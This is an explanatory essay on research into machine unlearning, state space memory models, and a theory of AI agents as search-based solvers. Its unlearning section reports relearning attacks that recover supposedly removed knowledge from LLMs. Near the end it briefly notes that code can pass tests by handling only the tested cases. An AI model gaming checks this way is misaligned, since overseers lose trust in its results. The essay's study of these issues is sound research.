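Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the result. Two numbers, ε and δ, set the limit. If someone tests whether an example was in the training data and accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the test will detect a real member at most e^ε·α + δ of the time. With ε = 1, δ close to zero and α = 5%, that is about 14%. The protection weakens quickly for related examples, such as several pictures by one artist. With three pictures, the exponent triples and the limit on detection exceeds 100%. The noise also suppresses what a model learns from rare cases,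 so accuracy may fall most for under-represented groups.

Soatto recommended compartmentalised training to Amazon Science. This method splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and combines the sub-models' answers. If a shard turns out to contain forbidden data, the developer discards or retrains its sub-model. The others are unaffected because they weren't trained on that shard. Unlike selective forgetting, this method doesn't require an estimate of how much each example affected the weights.

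The amount of retraining depends on how the removed examples are spread across the shards. With 100 equal shards, removing one example means retraining on 1% of the data, while removing a hundred examples chosen at random would mean retraining on about 63%. It therefore helps to put data that are likely to be removed together, such as a collection under a temporary licence, in the same shard. But a sub-model trained on a single narrow source tends to be biased, and many small shards produce weak sub-models that all have to run for every answer. Achille and colleagues reproduce results in which the best methods reduce the computation for a request to as little as 0.3% of full retraining, but with higher error than a model trained on all the data at once. They recommend a large "safe core" of data to limit this increase in error.

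The case for planning ahead is strong when a developer knows which data might have to be removed, but weaker for text collected from the whole web, where the same passage may appear in many shards. Regulators often use "algorithmic disgorgement" to mean deleting the entire model. Amazon sells AI models and would benefit if courts accepted partial removal instead. The paper also asserts, without legal argument, that the "style" of a dataset is generally not among its protectable elements, a position convenient for a model vendor.

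### Removal does not control what a model produces

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers confuse removing the effect of training data from a model with suppressing certain outputs. Doing one does not achieve the other, so a developer could remove the data's effect completely and still break the law. The group, which includes computer scientists and legal scholars, has since extended the argument in a NeurIPS 2025 paper and a longer revision.

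Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so it resembles a model that has had all such images removed. Yet it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because some of the licensed pictures are holiday photographs that include him. Removing those photographs as well might not be enough to prevent this, and removing every cartoon mouse would also delete many images that infringe nobody's rights.

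Privacy raises the same difficulty, because a model that has never seen a person's medical records may still infer an illness from data about similar people and a few details in the user's question. A user can also put the deleted information into the question, and the model can reason with it as if it had never been removed. Filters on the output can help, but a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system still contains the information.

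Achille and colleagues had conceded much of this a year earlier. They write that a disgorged model may still produce output similar to the deleted data and that "this is not a bug". Their reason is that a sentence may be the most likely answer to a question whether or not the model has seen it. They add that blocking such outputs could make the model less private, because the block depends on the deleted data. They also say that disgorgement can't replace careful data collection and licensing.

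The two papers therefore differ less on the mathematics than on how useful removal is. If a person has withdrawn consent for the use of their data, the law may require removal itself, and Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression might then be irrelevant. If the complaint is that a model draws a protected character or explains how to make a poison, the definition in *Eternal Sunshine* doesn't address it, because a model retrained without the data would meet that definition perfectly and might still give the offending answer.

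### Unlearning in large language models

Recent tests on large language models mostly support the 2019 warning about hiding. Developers usually adjust a finished model until it stops giving certain answers, but the information often survives. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger, a stricter version of Golatkar's relearning test. They had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them and then asked about the others. If the two groups are unrelated, the model can't have learned the second from the first, so any recovered answers must already have been in the weights. Recovery rates exceeded 88% even for leading methods.

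*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) finds that existing unlearning methods suppress sensitive outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in the model's internal representations. The paper calls the result "an illusion of forgetting".

One explanation for why unlearning can be undone uses the same geometry as Achille's work on generalisation. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), negative preference optimisation, a common unlearning method, leaves the model in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights are enough to reverse the unlearning. Newer methods train the model against the worst small change an attacker could make, so that it settles in a flat region. This makes the information harder to recover, but does not prove that it has gone.

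Repeated requests to remove data cause further problems. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting* handled ten requests in a row without serious damage, but its models only classified images and were designed to allow forgetting. *MLUBench* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text, and finds that successive rounds of unlearning corrupt the weights of the language component. In one such model, Qwen3-VL-4B, a single round sharply reduced performance on material it was supposed to keep.

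None of these results counts against compartmentalised training, which keeps data separate from the start. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, nobody can add compartments to an existing model such as Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model, and training with them at that scale would be very expensive.

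## Memory and time in reasoning models and AI agents

Achille's work on forgetting treats what a model keeps from its data as a possible liability, but he and Luca Zancato also study how a model can keep more. They have been co-authors since "Predicting Training Time Without Training" (2020), which estimates how long a pretrained network will take to fine-tune without fine-tuning it. Their later papers are about language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and write by repeatedly predicting the next one.

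### Fading and exact memory

Most language models are Transformers, which keep recent tokens exactly. At token t, the model compares a query q_t with a key k_i for every token in its context, the stretch of text it can see. It then averages the tokens' values v_i, giving the best matches the most weight:

y_t = Σ exp(q_t·k_i) v_i / Σ exp(q_t·k_i).

This gives excellent recall, but doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and anything that falls outside the context is lost completely. A state space model, such as Mamba, instead summarises everything it has read in a "state" x of fixed size, which it updates with each new token u:

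x_{t+1} = A(u_t)x_t + B(u_t)u_t.

Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but old information fades. If A is always 0.9, about 0.5% of a token's original contribution is left after 50 steps.

*B'MOJO* (2024), by Zancato, Seshadri and colleagues including Achille, Golatkar and Soatto, describes a model that combines a state, which carries a fading summary of the whole text, with a separate store that keeps selected tokens exactly. At each new token, a simple formula predicts the state space component's output from its recent outputs. If the error is larger than the smallest error recorded in the store, the model adds the token. It then applies attention to the most recent tokens, the summary and the store together. In a long contract, such a model would ideally let the standard clauses fade and store the account number.

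One test required models to memorise random pairs of items and return one half of a pair when given the other. B'MOJO was more accurate than Mamba or a simple hybrid with the same amount of memory, and its lead grew with the number of pairs. A Transformer that could see all the pairs always scored 100%. The researchers also trained language models from scratch and tested them on six sets of short questions and on SWDE, which involves finding facts in long web pages.

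| Model | Average on short questions (1.4 billion weights) | SWDE (790 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 51.9% | 61.2% |
| Mamba | 48.6% | 17.4% |
| Simple hybrid | 44.8% | 8.4% |
| B'MOJO | 49.1% | 23.4% |

At the larger size, B'MOJO predicted ordinary text as well as the Transformer did, but it was far behind on SWDE, where exact recall matters most. On two sets of questions about long documents, the full B'MOJO, which includes the exact store, did worse than both Mamba and a version with only fading memory. A B'MOJO model trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens kept getting better at prediction as texts grew to 32,000. The gain in speed is modest, and the paper gives it as up to 10% in one place and 15% in another.

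The largest B'MOJO model had 1.4 billion weights, while the largest language models have trillions. Zancato and colleagues say they can't tell whether the design would compete at a larger scale. They add that larger models could spread misinformation, and they call for research on making models easier to control and less likely to make things up.

PICASO (2025), another paper that Achille co-wrote, merges the states that a state space model builds from separate documents, so that the order of the documents doesn't matter. *Priming* (2026) describes how to avoid training a hybrid from scratch by converting a finished Transformer, using fewer than 0.5% of the tokens in the Transformer's original training. In the post *Can we change an AI model's architecture without retraining it from scratch?*, Zancato (2026) reports that conversion takes under 1% of the original training and makes the model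 up to twice as fast. Amazon credits the post to Zancato alone, so it isn't evidence that Achille took part.

### Searching for checkable answers

B'MOJO was meant to support transductive inference, Vladimir Vapnik's term for reasoning about the problem at hand instead of applying a rule fixed during training. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) develops a theory of transductive inference for tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests or proving a theorem with a proof checker. For a problem x and a proposed answer y, the checker computes a function f(x, y), which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

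A computer can solve any such task that has a solution by trying every possible y, but this can take too long. An answer 100 bits long has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. A solver could therefore find the answer eventually without learning anything, but it needs to learn in order to find it quickly.

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a "universal search" that is nearly as good as the best method for every task of this kind. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time, so that a program of ℓ bits gets a share of about 2^(−ℓ). If the best program for the task, A, would take time T_A on its own, the search takes at most

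T_U ≤ 2^(ℓ(A)) · T_A,

apart from the overhead of running many programs at once. The factor 2^(ℓ(A)) depends on the length of the program and stays the same for harder instances of the task. It is also enormous. If A is 30 bits long and takes one second, the search could take 34 years, and most useful programs are far longer than 30 bits.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, pointed out in the 1980s that experience can reduce this factor. If many successful programs contain the same routine, giving that routine a short name shortens every program that uses it, so the search reaches those programs sooner.

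### Information as speed

Levin's result concerns ordinary programs. A reasoning model works through a "chain of thought", a series of written intermediate steps that it chooses partly at random. The length of one successful chain is a poor measure of the effort involved, because a lucky guess can make it very short. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length by the probability of the chain and call the result proper time:

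τ = min T(h)/ν(h),

where h is a chain that reaches the solution, T(h) is its number of steps, ν(h) is the probability that the model produces it, and the minimum is over all such chains. A ten-step chain that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts has a proper time of 10,000, the same as a 10,000-step chain that it follows every time.

They prove that a search with access to the model's probabilities can find the solution in at most about 2τ steps. The search keeps many unfinished chains open and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. Running one chain after another until each finishes can take infinitely long on average, because a chain may never end. In their theory, a language model alone is therefore not an optimal solver, and an agent has to use it within a search procedure.

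The main theorem follows from writing the probability as ν(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)). Here ℓ(h) is the number of bits it takes to single out the chain for someone who has the model. Proper time then takes the same form as Levin's bound:

τ = 2^(ℓ(h)) · T(h).

After training on a dataset D, the description length changes to ℓ(h|D). For the same chain, T(h) cancels out:

speed-up = 2^(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)), or log₂(speed-up) = I(h:D).

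I(h:D) is the algorithmic information that the solution and the training data share. In its ideal form, it uses the Kolmogorov complexity K(h), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs h:

I(h:D) = K(h) − K(h|D),

where K(h|D) is the length of the shortest such program that has access to D. If the data are no help, the two lengths are equal and there is no speed-up. If the solution takes 30 bits to describe without the data and 20 bits with them, they share 10 bits, and the search is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times faster. The 34-year search above would take 12 days. The same rule applies to a hint in the user's prompt, which can carry 10 useful bits in a few tokens.

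The theorem depends largely on how proper time is defined, and Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the rest is simple algebra. The equation compares the time to find the same chain before and after training, so it leaves out any gain from learning a shorter chain. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the ideal form of I(h:D) cannot be measured. One can still calculate ℓ for a particular model from the probabilities it gives to each token.

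They also show that if a process q generates both the training data and the new tasks, the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed K(q), the length of the shortest program that describes the process. If the process is simple, a model soon learns everything that could make it faster, and more data doesn't help. Learning helps most when the process draws on an endless supply of reusable facts, a few common and most rare.

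Human language seems to be like this. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information that one stretch of n tokens shares with the next grows in proportion to n^β, with β at about 0.8. Assuming a generalised version of the law, Achille and Soatto derive

log(speed-up) = T^β − βT/n^(1−β)

for a chain of T tokens after training on n tokens. Longer problems therefore benefit more from learning, but they also need more data. The paper's estimate that chains of 10,000 tokens need about 100,000 training tokens appears to contain a slip. It assumes that n grows as T^1.25, whereas the paper's own formula, n ∝ T^(1/(1−β)), gives an exponent of 5 when β is 0.8. That would mean something like 10²⁰ tokens. Achille and Soatto do say that their figure is far too low for training from scratch, though for other reasons.

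Hilberg's law also gives a theoretical reason for B'MOJO's growing store. A fixed-size state can carry forward only a limited amount of information, so a model that relies on one will eventually be unable to retain everything that helps predict later text, if the text follows the law.

### Brute force without insight

If developers reward a model only for correct answers and give it unlimited computing power, it can earn the full reward by universal search and doesn't need to learn anything from its data. For instance, a chess program with unlimited time could find the best move by examining every possible continuation.

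When time is limited, the amount a model must learn depends on how much faster it has to solve a task. A task that takes 2³⁰ steps without learning requires 10 bits of shared information if the budget is 2²⁰ steps, 5 bits if it is 2²⁵, and none if it is 2³⁰. Achille and Soatto therefore expect the information a model retains to rise and then fall as models and their time budgets grow together. At first, the weights have room for more information and the model solves more tasks. Once it can solve them all within the budget, extra time lets it rely more on search, so it needs to retain less. They call this later stage the "savant" regime.

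They prove that a model with unlimited computing power need not learn, but not that larger real models learn less. Training may preserve useful information even when the reward no longer requires it, and real computing budgets are far too small for blind search, even for a 100-bit answer. Their curve of rising and falling information is an illustration rather than a measurement, and they describe the savant regime as a possible failure.

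Soatto published a popular account of the theory, *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time*, on Amazon Science in February 2026. Its subtitle makes the much bolder claim that AI models "become less insightful, not more" as they grow. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that larger models use more computation per solved problem when difficulty is held constant.

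### Charging for time

The remedy that Achille and Soatto propose is to subtract a cost for time from the reward R:

R − λ log τ,

where λ sets the price. By the main theorem, this is the same as adding λ·I(h:D), apart from a constant, so a penalty on time encourages the model to retain useful information. They note that developers of many reasoning models already use similar penalties to save money, and argue that these should also improve what the models learn.

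An agent also has to decide when to stop looking for a better answer. Here the paper borrows a result by the economist Martin Weitzman about opening boxes that contain unknown prizes. For each possible line of reasoning, the agent calculates a threshold z from

average of max(R − z, 0) = cost of trying it.

Suppose another attempt reduces an agent's payoff by 0.05 and has a 20% chance of producing an answer worth 1. The agent breaks even on another attempt when its best answer so far is worth z, where 0.2 × (1 − z) = 0.05, so z is 0.75. It should try again if its best answer is worth 0.6 and stop if it is worth 0.8. This rule is optimal only if the agent knows the odds and the outcomes are independent. A real agent has to learn to forecast its own chances. Achille co-wrote a 2025 paper with Michael Kleinman and others on adaptive control of reasoning effort.

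Two Amazon projects apply related ideas to practical agents. Soatto's Amazon Science essay introduces AI Functions, an open-source library in which a programmer describes in ordinary language what a function should do and sets conditions that its inputs and results must meet. If the AI's code fails a condition, the AI tries again. The conditions act as the checker in the theory. The essay does not link Achille to the library. *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (Golatkar, 2026) considers the cost of training and offers five lessons on helping agents learn more from each run.

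### Less information or more?

In Achille's early theory, a network should keep as little information about its training set as the task allows, whereas in the theory of universal solvers, a reasoning model should keep as much as possible. Achille and Soatto note this contrast and argue that the two theories apply to different settings. An image classifier can't check its answer, so memorised quirks of the training photographs may cause errors. A solver with a reliable checker rejects wrong guesses, so useless memories only take up time and space, while a fact that was irrelevant during training may help with a later problem.

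They also give an example in which memorising is more useful than understanding. An animal may do better to remember how fast a feather falls than to work it out from the laws of physics, even though the remembered rule fails in a vacuum. The calculation might take so long that the answer would be useless.

The early theory measures everything the weights retain about the training set, including the noise in a particular photograph, while I(h:D) measures only what helps with a new problem h. A model could in principle score low on the first measure and high on the second, but nobody knows in advance which facts will be useful, so in practice the advice is to retain a great deal. This advice is in some tension with Achille's work on model disgorgement, because a model that retains more has more to remove.

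AI agents that do machine-learning research are a good test of the reply. Such an agent proposes a method, checks its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test examples) and uses the score to decide what to try next. It has a checker, but it could still overfit by finding methods that happen to suit those examples. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) observes that benchmark-driven research has produced surprisingly little overfitting, and uses AI agents to test whether this is because successful strategies are highly compressible. Aaron Roth, who wrote *The Ethical Algorithm* with Kearns, concludes in *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?* (2026) that the agents' strategies fit into a few tokens and that this prevents memorisation.

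A standard calculation shows why short descriptions help. Only 2¹⁰⁰ strategies can be described in exactly 100 bits. With a benchmark of 10,000 examples, one can be 95% confident that none of these strategies does more than about 6 percentage points better on the benchmark than on new data. A strategy that memorises the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions could take 10,000 bits to describe.

Roth's explanation is much closer to Achille's early theory than to the later one. It is consistent with the theorems about universal solvers, because a benchmark score only estimates what the researchers want, and Achille and Soatto explicitly exclude tasks in which the solver must learn the reward itself. But it limits their reply, because a checker makes memorisation harmless only if passing the check is the whole goal. Even in their own example of writing code, a program can pass a set of tests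 by handling only the cases in them.

The two accounts may still be compatible. Rearranging the definition of shared information gives

K(h) = I(h:D) + K(h|D).

A research strategy may take only a few tokens to describe because the language model already encodes much about machine learning. In that case, the remaining description, K(h|D), is short because the shared information, I(h:D), is large. An agent would then do best to retain as much as possible from its general training and as little as possible about the benchmark used to score it.
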